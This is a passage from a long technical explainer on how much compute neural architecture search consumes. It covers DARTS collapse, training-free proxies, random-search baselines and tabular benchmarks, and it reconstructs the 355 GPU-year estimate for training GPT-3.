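The cause is a cell made up mostly or entirely of skip connections. *DisWOT* (2023) reports that ENAS chose a cell in this space with four skip connections and two average-pooling operations. None of these six operations has weights, so only the parts of the network outside the cells can learn.

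The usual explanation is that skip connections have an early advantage over convolutions. Early in the search, the convolutions have nearly random weights and scramble their input. A skip connection passes the input on intact and also lets the training signal reach earlier layers, so its α grows. Because the shares add up to 1, the convolutions' shares shrink, and they then learn more slowly. This does little harm until the end of the search, because the convolutions still contribute to the supernet until the search deletes them.

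Researchers have published repairs ever since, from *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) to *Λ-DARTS* (2022), which brings the choices made in different cells into line. Other repairs include:

- stopping the search before skip connections take over, or capping their number
- penalising solutions where a small change in α causes a large change in validation error, since deleting operations is a large change
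- drawing one operation per link at each step instead of blending them all, so that the search trains networks more like the final one

The last of these, used in a method called GDAS, raised the accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 to 93.61%. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) lists a later method, DrNAS, at 94.36%, almost exactly the best possible. The collapse is therefore avoidable, but someone searching a new space would have to train the chosen network and compare it with others to detect a collapse, because they would have no table of true accuracies to check.

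### Shortening each test

The oldest way to cut the cost is to compare networks using a proxy, a shorter or smaller training run, as NASNet and the Evolved Transformer both did. How well a proxy ranks networks depends heavily on the details. In *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) checked a proxy called EcoNAS, which trains each network at about a quarter of its width, on images at a quarter of the resolution, for a tenth of the epochs. The original EcoNAS study had reported a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.87 with full training on 50 networks, but the correlation was 0.61 on all 15,625 networks in NAS-Bench-201.

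A different setting, with half the width, half the resolution and 15 epochs, reached 0.80 in slightly less time. Abdelfattah and colleagues could identify it because they had the true accuracy of every architecture in the space, which is not available in a real search.

They also found that much of the apparent saving disappears on real hardware. The EcoNAS test needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of one normal epoch, and full training takes 200 epochs, so the test needs about 2,000 times less arithmetic than full training. But on a GTX 1080Ti it took as long as 5 normal epochs, making it only 40 times faster. Such tiny networks presumably leave most of the chip idle.

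Instead of reading off the accuracy when a short run stops, a program can extrapolate the learning curve. One common formula is a power law:

> accuracy after *n* epochs = c − a × n^(−b)

If a network reaches 70% after 1 epoch, 80% after 4 and 85% after 16, the fitted curve has c = 90, a = 20 and b = 0.5, and it predicts 88.6% after 200 epochs. Real curves are noisier, and training schedules that lower the learning rate late in the run can change their shape. Any early test also risks rejecting networks that learn slowly but finish well.

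### Predicting accuracy from the design

A trained predictor reduces the number of candidates that need training. Researchers train a sample of networks, fit a model that predicts accuracy from a description of the architecture, and use it to rank the rest with almost no further compute. But training the sample still takes a lot of compute, since Chen and colleagues put its size at 2,000 to 50,000 networks. At 0.7 GPU-hours each, the time for one NAS-Bench-201 network, that is between 58 and 1,458 GPU-days. A predictor fitted to one search space also may not work in another.

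Qin, Auras and colleagues (2025, *ONNX-Net*) tried to build a predictor that works for any network architecture. They collected 649,596 pairs of architectures and accuracies from existing benchmarks and converted every network into text in a common format. Each line gives an operation, its inputs, its settings and the size of its output. They then trained a language model to predict from this text which networks are more accurate.

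The predictor transfers well between similar spaces. After training on only 200 networks from NAS-Bench-101, it ranked networks in NAS-Bench-201 with a ρ of 0.739, and training on 50,000 raised that only to 0.747. Between NAS-Bench-101 and *einspace*, a much more varied space, ρ was 0.264 after 200 networks and fell to 0.155 after 5,000, so the predictor learned patterns from the extra data that did not transfer. Leaving a space out of the training data also usually made the rankings worse, and on the NATS-Bench family τ fell from 0.788 to 0.390.

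A predictor like this can therefore save most of the compute needed to search a space that resembles those already explored. It is much less useful for finding a new kind of architecture, where the potential gain is greatest. The collection also consists mainly of small image networks, which Qin and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Scoring networks without training them

Zero-cost proxies score a network while its weights are still random. White and colleagues report that this often takes less than 5 seconds per network. Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, compute their score as follows:

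1. Build the candidate with random weights and feed it a batch of images, usually 128.
2. For each image, write down a 1 for every unit that is active and a 0 for every unit that is not. (The units output zero when their input is negative.) The result is a binary code for the image.
3. For every pair of images, count the units on which the two codes agree, and put the counts in a square table, K.
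4. The score is the logarithm of the determinant of K.

Suppose a network has 4 units and the batch has 2 images. If the images' codes are 1100 and 1010, they agree on 2 units. K then has 4s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere, so its determinant is 4 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 12 and the score is log 12 = 2.48. If the codes are 1100 and 1101, they agree on 3 units, and the score falls to log 7 = 1.95. Identical codes give a determinant of zero. The idea is that a network will have trouble learning to tell two images apart if it responds to them in the same way.

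With this score, Mellor and colleagues took 30 seconds to find a NAS-Bench-201 network with 92.81% accuracy. The score ranked networks in that benchmark fairly well, with a τ of 0.574 on CIFAR-10, but τ was only 0.285 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.223 on networks from AmoebaNet's space. Replacing the images with random noise made little difference, so the score seems to depend on the architecture and very little on the task.

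SynFlow, another popular proxy, uses no images. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of a quantity that depends only on the weights, then adds up the products. Abdelfattah and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.74 on NAS-Bench-201, and *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) reports the same value. ONNX-Net does equally well after training on 50,000 networks from another space. On NAS-Bench-101, SynFlow's ρ drops to 0.37.

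Counting a network's weights can work better than these methods, since bigger networks tend to be more accurate. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) compares the networks selected from NAS-Bench-201 using different scores for CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset with 100 classes. Choosing by weight count gave a network with 71.11% accuracy. The best of the eight proxies gave one with 68.89%, and SynFlow gave one with 62.22%. The best network in the space reaches 73.51%.

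### ImageNet in four GPU-hours

Chen and colleagues combined two scores. The first counts the distinct on-off patterns a network produces for different inputs, which indicates how complicated a function it can represent. The second indicates how easily the network will train. For every pair of images, the program calculates how much a weight change that affects the output for one image also affects the output for the other. It puts the results in a matrix and divides the largest eigenvalue by the smallest to get the second score. A large ratio means the network will learn some patterns far more slowly than others.

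On NAS-Bench-201, the pattern count and the ratio both correlated modestly with accuracy. The τ was 0.5 for the count and −0.42 for the ratio (lower ratios are better). A τ of 0.5 means the count still puts one pair of architectures in four in the wrong order.

The search also uses fewer tests. It starts with a supernet that contains every operation, removes each operation in turn, and measures how both scores change. It ranks the operations on each score, adds the two ranks, and deletes the least useful operation on each link. It repeats this until each link has one operation left. In NAS-Bench-201, with 6 links and 5 operations, this takes 6 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2) = 84 tests, instead of one for each of the 15,625 possible architectures.

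On ImageNet, the search took four GPU-hours and found a network with an error of 24.5%. In the same size class, NASNet's error was 26.0% and DARTS's was 26.7%, although both had searched on CIFAR-10. A repaired version of DARTS that searched directly on ImageNet reached 24.2% in 3.8 GPU-days. NASNet's search took 12,000 times as many GPU-hours as the four-hour search, which lost no accuracy in this comparison. Good scores in such a search space may not be evidence of a good search, because even random choices do fairly well there.

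The two scores look unreliable outside the spaces where Chen and colleagues tested them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, compared about twenty methods on four spaces. NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-101 vary the operations and connections, TransNAS-Bench-101 covers several vision tasks, and the last space, from NATS-Bench, varies only the widths of the layers. These are some of the values of ρ:

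| Method | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.510 | 0.824 |
| SynFlow | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.555 | 0.891 |
| Mellor and colleagues | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.488 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| CoRA-NAS, no training | 0.927 | 0.664 | 0.750 | 0.747 |
| CoRA-NAS, some training | 0.946 | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.894 |

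### Adding a little training back

The first stage of CoRA-NAS ranks all the candidates without training any of them, using five existing scores that include the number of weights, SynFlow, and the score from Mellor and colleagues. It adds the logarithms of each network's ranks, so a very low rank on any one score counts heavily against the network. It drops any score that clearly disagrees with the others, which happened only on NAS-Bench-101.

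The second stage trains about 6.4% of the candidates for about 15% of the normal time, which takes roughly 1% of the compute needed to train them all. It extrapolates their learning curves, compares the result with the first ranking and fits a model that predicts where that ranking is wrong. It then uses the model to correct the scores of all the other candidates. This helped most where the layers varied only in width, raising ρ from 0.747 to 0.894. Without training, the combined score had been worse there than counting weights.

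One per cent can still be a lot of compute. On NAS-Bench-201, the second stage trains 1,000 networks for 30 of 200 epochs. At 0.7 GPU-hours for a full run, that comes to 4.4 GPU-days, about the same as Liu and colleagues' four DARTS searches. In the DARTS space, CoRA-NAS took 1.76 GPU-days and found a network with a CIFAR-10 error of 2.81%. Under the same conditions, the network chosen by AZ-NAS, a strong method that needs no training, had an error of 3.11%. Liu and colleagues had reported a lower error than either, 2.76%, eight years earlier.

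Yang and colleagues also show that a score that ranks networks well overall can still put a poor one first. For CIFAR-100 in the width space, the network with the highest corrected score reached only 67.60% accuracy, because one misleading learning curve had inflated its score. Briefly training a shortlist of networks and choosing from those gave 70.24%.

Their method did poorly on a set of recurrent networks for language, where ρ was only about 0.3. Training each network in that set for 8 epochs and comparing the validation errors gave a ρ of about 0.92. Early validation errors were therefore informative, but the method could not generalize from the few networks it had trained to the rest.

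### The cost of training the winner

None of these methods shortens the final training run, which now often takes more compute than the search.

| Search | GPU-days for the search | Chip | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2,000 | P100 | 2.65% |
| ENAS | 0.45 | GTX 1080Ti | 2.89% |
| DARTS, four runs | 4 | GTX 1080Ti | 2.76% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.05 | GTX 1080Ti | 2.63% |

Liu and colleagues took 1.5 GPU-days to train the final DARTS network on CIFAR-10, 30 times as long as Chen and colleagues' whole search on that dataset. Training the DARTS network on ImageNet took 12 GPU-days. Training a network of similar size from Chen and colleagues' four-hour search would take roughly 70 times as much computing as finding it.

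## Did the searches find better networks than people or chance?

A search that tests thousands of candidates will nearly always return one that scores well. To see what the compute contributed, we have to compare the winner with networks that people designed, and with networks picked at random from the same search space and trained in the same way. Real and colleagues ran a random search at full scale, but the papers on methods that use less compute included only small random comparisons. Li and Talwalkar (2019) point out in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that the ENAS comparison used one random network, and the DARTS comparison used 24 on images and 8 on text.

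### Random search with a fair budget

Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and tried two versions of it.

The first used early stopping. It trained each random network for one epoch, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this with the best quarter of those, up to 300 epochs. Most networks were stopped early, so the average one took 19 minutes on a P100 for CIFAR-10, compared with 4 GPU-hours in the DARTS paper's random baseline.

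The second version was roughly ENAS without the controller. The program trained the shared weights on randomly drawn networks, used those weights to score thousands of other networks, and retrained the best.

| Method | GPU-days, images | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in the DARTS paper | 4 | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% | 56.4 |
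| Random with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% | 55.9 |

Testing more than 700 random networks instead of 24 closed about half the gap to DARTS on images. Much of the apparent advantage of search had come from testing too few random networks.

The results for weight sharing are less solid than they look. The 2.85% error comes from the best of six runs, which averaged 2.92%, and a second run on text gave a perplexity of 56.5, worse than DARTS. Li and Talwalkar had also adjusted their method's settings until it did well. Their evidence supports the claim that random search performs nearly as well as DARTS, but not that it performs better.

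On text, people still designed better networks than the searches found. A hand-designed recurrent network with an improved output layer had already reached a perplexity of 54.4, although Li and Talwalkar expect the same layer would have helped their network too. Tuning the training settings of an ordinary hand-designed network gave 56.3, the same perplexity that the ENAS paper reported for its searched network.

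### Results that others could not repeat

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from three leading conferences in 2018 and 2019. Repeating a result exactly requires the code for both the search and the final training, a record of any tuning, and the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Six papers came with both kinds of code, one with only the final training code, and five with neither. None came with seeds, so nobody could repeat any of the 12 exactly.

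A looser test is whether a new run gives a similar result. DARTS passed, with an error of 2.78% against the published 2.76%. ENAS did not pass on text. Li and Talwalkar trained its published architecture with the published code and could not reach the reported perplexity of 56.3, and the DARTS team had earlier got 58.6 for the same architecture. The ENAS team later released new code that it said reproduced the result, but Li and Talwalkar had not checked it.

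Most of the 12 papers reported only the best network found, apparently from a single search. This is risky when rankings are unstable. DARTS picked its best network after 100 epochs of training. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS, the network that ranked first of four after 100 epochs ranked last after 600.

### Training mattered more than architecture

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, asked how much a search improves on the average network in its own search space. They took eight methods and five image datasets. For each pair, they trained eight networks that the method had found and eight random ones, using the same training recipe for both. They then calculated:

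> relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of searched networks − accuracy of random networks) / accuracy of random networks

The improvement was negative in 13 of the 40 cases and averaged 0.14% across all 40. Only one method, a descendant of DARTS called PDARTS, beat the random average on every dataset. This is an easier test than Li and Talwalkar's, because it compares each method with the average random network, not the best of several hundred. The methods' designers had tuned them on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues did not retune them for the other four datasets, which may have hurt their results.

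They then compared the sources of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Apart from the second row, all the figures are for the DARTS space:

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All the training tricks, against none | more than 3 |
| Best search method, against the average random network in its space | 0.69 |
| Best of 214 random networks, against the worst | 1.38 |
| DARTS's operations, against a deliberately poor set | 0.18 |
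| Same network, trained with a different seed | 0.13 on average, 0.39 at most |

The tricks include blanking out patches of the training images, distorting the images in other ways, training for 1,500 epochs instead of 600, and widening the network. With all of them, the best of eight random networks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. When a paper introduced a new search method and a better training recipe together, most of the gain could therefore have come from the recipe.

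The last row of the table is relevant to the low-compute tests that researchers use to rank candidates. Yang and colleagues fully trained 32 random networks twice, with different seeds. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of only 0.48, which means they agreed on the order of about three pairs of networks in four. Much of the compute in these searches went into choosing between networks that differed by about as much as the noise.

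### Human design moved into the search space

The 214 random networks averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS result, 97.24%, is within one standard deviation of that average. Random networks do this well because people had already made most of the decisions that matter. In the DARTS space, they had fixed the number of cells, how the cells connect, where the image shrinks and how many inputs each node has. They had also restricted the operations to ones known to work. The search made only the remaining choices, and even giving it a poor set of operations lowered accuracy by just 0.18 points. Changing the number of cells made a much larger difference.

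A less carefully built space punishes bad choices, as the collapse of DARTS in NAS-Bench-201 showed.

Part of a search space's design can come from earlier searches. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined the search space of ProxylessNAS, an efficient method for finding networks that run on phones. Its designers had fixed the number of filters in each layer at nearly the values found by MnasNet, a search that trained thousands of candidates from scratch. When Bender and colleagues replaced those values with simple doubling rules and searched again, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points. The low compute figure for ProxylessNAS therefore leaves out some of the compute and labour behind its result.

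### Looking up the answers in a table

Fair comparisons require many repeated searches, and few groups had enough compute to run them. Tabular benchmarks reduce the compute needed by providing results that anyone can look up. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) used more than 100 TPU-years to build the table for *NAS-Bench-101*, then ran 500 searches with each of several strategies by looking up every result. Without the table, those experiments would have taken over 900 TPU-years.

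A good search strategy did beat chance. Evolution overtook random search after about 25 candidates and reached random search's final result about five times faster. Random search had a budget equivalent to 115 TPU-days, or roughly 5,000 training runs, so evolution needed about 1,000 runs to match it.

A little probability shows why random search starts so well and finishes so poorly. If a fraction *p* of a space is good enough, the chance that *n* random picks include at least one good network is:

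> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Picking 300 networks at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one in the top 1%. But a random pick in NAS-Bench-101 has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being one of the dozen best architectures, so it takes about 35,000 picks to have a 50% chance of finding one. Evolutionary search can do better because similar architectures have similar accuracy. About 35% of the space is within six small changes of one of the best networks, and accuracy can help guide the search over roughly that distance.

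The advantage is real but small in accuracy. These are averages over 500 searches in *NAS-Bench-201*, along with a ResNet, a type of network that people designed in 2015:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| Evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| ResNet | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| Best in the space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

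Evolution closed about a third of the gap between random search and the best network on each dataset. None of the ten methods Dong and Yang tested matched the ResNet on CIFAR-10. On the two harder datasets, evolution beat the ResNet by 1 to 2 points, even though evolution had searched using only CIFAR-10.

The tables are limited evidence about search in general, because a space must be small for anyone to train every network in it. NAS-Bench-101 allows three operations and at most seven nodes per cell. Its best network reaches 94.32% accuracy, while NASNet reached 97.35% with a larger space and a heavier training recipe. *DAS* (2022) criticises NAS-Bench-101 for differing so much from the spaces that researchers normally search. Weight-sharing methods cannot use the NAS-Bench-101 table directly, and they still need hours of training to search NAS-Bench-201.

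Publishing the networks' results also makes it easy to cheat, even by accident. In NAS-Bench-201, the ResNet is the best CIFAR-10 network of its size, so a method that favours ResNet-like connections would do well there and perhaps nowhere else. Dong and Yang ask users not to build in such preferences. No table can show whether a search would find a new kind of network, because it includes only networks built from components its makers chose.

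### The searched networks that people used

EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, both from 2019, became widely used image networks, and both came partly from search.

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched the MnasNet space for a small network with a good balance between accuracy and arithmetic. Their program maximised:

> accuracy × (FLOP / target)^(−0.07)

Halving the arithmetic multiplies this score by 2^0.07, or about 1.05, so a network with 73.4% accuracy would score the same as one with 77% accuracy that needed twice the arithmetic. The winning network, EfficientNet-B0, reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The hand-designed ResNet-50 reached 76.0% with nearly five times as many weights and about eleven times as much arithmetic per image.

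Search produced only this smallest member of the family. Tan and Le made the larger ones with a scaling rule that multiplies the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15 at each step. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to the depth and to the squares of the width and resolution, so each step roughly doubles it (1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.92). The largest network, B7, matched the ImageNet record of 84.3% accuracy with 8.4 times fewer weights than the previous holder, an enlarged AmoebaNet. The scaling rule also improved hand-designed networks, so the family's results are only partly due to search.

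MobileNetV3 also combined automated search with human design. According to *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), its designers started the larger version from a network found by the earlier MnasNet search and ran a new search for the smaller version. A second program then adjusted the number of filters in each layer, and the designers added other improvements. When Bender and colleagues retrained MobileNetV3, it was 2 points more accurate than the hand-designed MobileNetV2 and about a quarter faster.

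Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, put such gains in a longer perspective. They measured how much compute a network needs to learn to classify ImageNet as well as AlexNet did in 2012. By 2019 the figure had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months:

| Network | Reduction in training compute since AlexNet |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 11× |
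| ShuffleNet | 21× |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 25× |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 44× |

Hernandez and Brown list architecture search as one of five causes of the gain, along with sparser connections, normalising values inside the network, connections that skip layers, and choosing the right size. People designed every network in the table except the last, which improved on its predecessor by a factor of 1.8, or 15% of the whole gain on a logarithmic scale. Search may not account for all of that improvement, since just shrinking a ResNet-50 to a more suitable size made it 2.1 times more efficient on the same test.

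Their figures leave out the compute used by the search. Suppose a search uses as much compute as 1,000 training runs of the network it finds. If each later run saves 0.8 of a run's compute compared with training the older design, researchers must train the new network 1,250 times before the savings equal the compute used by the search. A network that runs on millions of phones can reach that point much sooner if each use also takes less compute.

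The biggest efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured came from the Transformer, which people designed by hand. It matched the translation quality of a leading design from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. The Transformer is built around attention, an operation that relates each word to every other. The image searches of the time chose among convolutions, pooling and similar operations, so they could not have found the Transformer with any amount of compute.

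### The reply to the critics

Bender and colleagues, including Quoc Le, answered the random-search criticism with a new method, TuNAS. They objected that most of the negative results came from small datasets, and some from very restricted search spaces. A method might also do badly just because it is hard to tune. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) cites evidence for another explanation, that weight sharing itself caused some of the failures.

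TuNAS shares weights and has a controller, like ENAS, but it searches on ImageNet for networks that run at a set speed on a phone. At the start, it trains all the shared weights more evenly before the controller begins to choose. Bender and colleagues compared it with random networks of the same speed in three spaces. These are accuracies on validation images:

| Search space | Size | One random network | Best of 50 | Best of 250 | TuNAS |
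|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 72.1% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | 10⁴³ | 71.7% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.6% |

One TuNAS search takes about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random networks. Training 250 random networks therefore took 8 to 17 times as much compute, but the best of them still scored 0.7 to 1.7 points below TuNAS. Increasing the number of random networks from 50 to 250 improved the best score by at most 0.3 points, so extra compute helped little without a good strategy. This is convincing evidence that search can beat chance on a realistic task.

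Bender and colleagues also concede part of the criticism. Retraining MobileNetV2 with their own settings raised its accuracy by 1.3 points. In published results it trailed ProxylessNAS by 2.6 points, but the gap fell to 1.6 when both networks had the same training. The researchers also found that earlier methods typically needed seven searches with different settings to hit a target speed, while TuNAS needs one. The compute for a single search therefore understates what the earlier methods typically required.

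The gap between TuNAS and chance widens in the larger spaces mainly because the random networks get worse. TuNAS gains only 0.3 points of accuracy from the smallest space to the largest, and in each space it roughly equals the best network already known there, which also came from a search. In the two larger spaces, however, TuNAS had to choose the number of filters in every layer, which the designers of the smallest space had fixed in advance, so the compute replaced that design work.

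## Where does the figure of 355 GPU-years for GPT-3 come from, and is it right?

The early searches trained thousands of small networks. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, is a language model trained in one long run that used more than a hundred times as much arithmetic as Zoph and Le's whole search. People often say that this run took 355 GPU-years and cost $4.6 million. Both figures come from Chuan Li's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), a blog post for Lambda, a GPU rental company. Li had to assume a speed for the chips. OpenAI later disclosed the speed it had measured, which gives about 405 GPU-years, so Li's figure was about 12% too low.

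### Reproducing the figure

The calculation requires the number of weights in GPT-3, the number of tokens it trained on, the speed of a chip and the price of renting one. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the weights. A layer of this kind of network has about 12 × width² weights, and GPT-3 has 96 layers with a width of 12,288.

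1. **Weights:** 96 × 12 × 12,288² = 173.9 billion. The tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers bring the total to 174.6 billion, which people round to 175 billion.
2. **Arithmetic:** 6 FLOP × 174.6 billion weights × 300 billion tokens = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. **Time:** 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 28 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 355 years on one V100, the NVIDIA chip that OpenAI used.
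4. **Price:** 355 years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 = $4.66 million, which Li gives as $4.6 million.

Li did only the last two steps and took the total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP from OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). That paper also gives the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Dividing the FLOP by 8.64 × 10¹⁹ gives 3,638, but the two figures agree because they are the same calculation in different units.

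The shortcut of 6 FLOP per weight omits the work of comparing each token with the others in the passage, because that work involves no weights. A better check is to use the fuller formula from Narayanan and colleagues, which includes it. For passages of 2,048 tokens, this adds 2,048 / (6 × 12,288), or 2.8%. The true addition is probably smaller, because every other layer in GPT-3 compares each token with only some of the others. The total is therefore accurate to within a few per cent.

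An earlier version of Li's post said that GPT-3 trained on 499 billion tokens, which is the size of the whole dataset. OpenAI actually trained it on 300 billion tokens drawn from that dataset, using some sources several times and less than half of others. Li later corrected the number, but the estimate of 355 years did not change because Li had not used the token count to calculate it. Anyone who calculates the figure from 499 billion tokens will get 593 years.

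### How fast did the chips run?

The assumed speed of 28 teraFLOP/s is much less certain than the total. A V100's ordinary arithmetic circuits peak at 14 teraFLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, and Li doubled this to get a peak for 16-bit numbers. But the chip also has tensor cores, which are built to multiply grids of numbers, most of the computation in training a language model. Li puts their peak at 112 teraFLOP/s, and Patterson and colleagues put it at 125. At those speeds, training GPT-3 would have taken 89 or 80 GPU-years.

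*Carbontracker* (2020), a paper about software that tracks the energy used in training, assumed that the fastest version of the V100 ran at its peak of 130 teraFLOP/s throughout. It estimated that training GPT-3 would take 27,956 GPU-days, or 77 GPU-years, and use 189 megawatt-hours of electricity.

OpenAI told Patterson and colleagues that its V100s had actually averaged 24.6 teraFLOP/s on GPT-3, about 20% of the tensor cores' peak:

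> 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.28 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 405 GPU-years

OpenAI had also measured the power each V100 drew, which was 330 watts including its share of the surrounding machine. The data centre used another 10% for cooling and other overheads. Over 405 GPU-years, that comes to 1,287 megawatt-hours, 6.8 times the *Carbontracker* estimate. Most of the gap, a factor of 5.3, arises because *Carbontracker* assumed the GPUs ran at peak speed. Patterson and colleagues convert the energy to 552 tonnes of CO₂, but this is less certain because they used the average carbon intensity of the US grid.

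Many accounts add that the run took 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s, but nobody measured either number. Patterson and colleagues took the 10,000 from an NVIDIA press release and calculated how long that many chips would need. OpenAI's paper says the models trained on "part of" a cluster provided by Microsoft, so the run may well have used fewer chips for longer. Patterson and colleagues point out that this would not change the energy used, and it would not change the GPU-years either.

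The estimate of 405 GPU-years depends on one number that OpenAI supplied privately, a speed of 24.6 teraFLOP/s, and the estimate may be too low. That speed may cover only steady running, as Reflection's headline figure for Beam does. If so, and if GPT-3's run lost the same share of its time as Beam's did, it took about 650 GPU-years.

### Why the rough assumption came out close

Li made two large errors that nearly cancel. He ignored the tensor cores, which understated the chip's peak speed by a factor of 4.5 (28 instead of 125). He also assumed that the chip always ran at its peak, which overstated utilisation by a factor of 5.1 (100% instead of 20%). The assumed speed was therefore only 14% too high.

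This was partly good judgement. Li explains in a footnote that tensor cores could in theory make training 8 times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but usually made it just under 2 times faster for image models and up to 4 times faster for some language models. A factor of 2 gives 28 teraFLOP/s. OpenAI's measured speed was 1.8 times the 32-bit peak, so Li was roughly right about how little of the tensor cores' speed would be usable. Still, a factor of 4 would have seemed just as reasonable for a language model and would have given 178 GPU-years.

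The chips ran so far below their peak partly because GPT-3 is too big for any one of them. Li calculates that its weights take 700 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, and a V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes, so just storing the weights takes 22 chips. OpenAI therefore had to divide the model, putting different layers on different chips and also splitting the calculations within a layer. Chips then spend time exchanging results and waiting for one another.

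Narayanan and colleagues give a formula for part of this waiting. Suppose the layers are divided among *p* groups of chips, and each batch of text passes through them in *m* pieces. The last group has nothing to do until the first piece reaches it, and the first group has to wait at the end while the others finish:

> idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) / m

With 8 groups and 32 pieces, the chips' idle time is 22% of their working time. Using more pieces reduces the idle time, but smaller pieces can use less of each chip's capacity.

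Better software can therefore reduce the GPU-years for the same model on the same chips. When Narayanan and colleagues merged many small operations into larger ones, training throughput for a model the size of GPT-3 rose from 113 to 135 teraFLOP/s on each A100, the chip that followed the V100. GPT-3's own utilisation was low even for its time. Four large Google models in Patterson and colleagues' comparison reached 28% to 39% of peak on Google's TPU v3 chips.

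Later writers sometimes repeated Li's assumption as a fact about the chip. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, gives 28 teraFLOP/s as the V100's speed for 16-bit numbers and uses it to estimate GPT-3's emissions at about 400 tonnes. Narayanan and colleagues give yet another figure, 288 years on a V100, without showing how they got it. Here are the estimates together:

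| Source | Speed of each V100 (teraFLOP/s) | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| *Carbontracker*, highest peak | 130 | 77 |
| Peak given by Patterson and colleagues | 125 | 80 |
| Tensor-core peak given by Li | 112 | 89 |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 35 (implied) | 288 |
| Li | 28 | 355 |
| Patterson and colleagues, measured by OpenAI | 24.6 | 405 |

The implied speed in the fourth row assumes the same total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

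### What the 355 GPU-years and $4.6 million cover

The figure of 355 GPU-years measures the total computing work, not how long OpenAI waited. That work takes 13 days on 10,000 chips, or about four months on 1,000. A single chip could not have done it in 355 years, because the model would not have fitted in its memory.

The $4.6 million is what a customer would have paid to rent the chips from Lambda. Li used a rate of $1.50 an hour, described as the lowest price available for a three-year reservation. At OpenAI's measured speed, the same rate gives a cost of $5.3 million. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's cluster, so its actual cost could have been quite different.

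Both figures cover only one training run of the largest model. OpenAI's paper describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The seven smaller ones have about 25 billion weights in total, so training them adds 14% to the arithmetic. OpenAI also trained at least six even smaller models for a graph. Any failed runs and tests of training settings would add more, as would serving users afterwards.

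Patterson and colleagues note that researchers rarely publish the compute they use before the final training run. A large model can take a month to train, so developers cannot repeat the full run many times and probably do most of their testing on smaller tasks. Patterson and colleagues cite one project, an automated search at Google, in which the exploration took roughly as much compute as the final training.

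OpenAI did not repeat GPT-3's final training run, although it had a good reason to. It had tried to remove text from the training data that overlapped with the tests it would use to evaluate the model, but a bug left some of the overlaps in. When the researchers found the bug, training the model again was too expensive to be feasible, so they estimated how much the overlaps had affected the results.

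The 355 GPU-years also don't include any architecture search. GPT-3 has almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, except that some layers compare each token with only some of the others. OpenAI chose the depth and width of each model partly to spread the work evenly over the GPUs. Earlier experiments suggested that, within a fairly broad range, these choices made little difference to the error.

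GPT-3 took roughly 116 times as many FLOP as Zoph and Le's search. The ratio in GPU-years is only six or seven because the search ran on K40s, which were much slower than the V100s used to count GPT-3's GPU-years.

### The 34 days on 1,024 A100s

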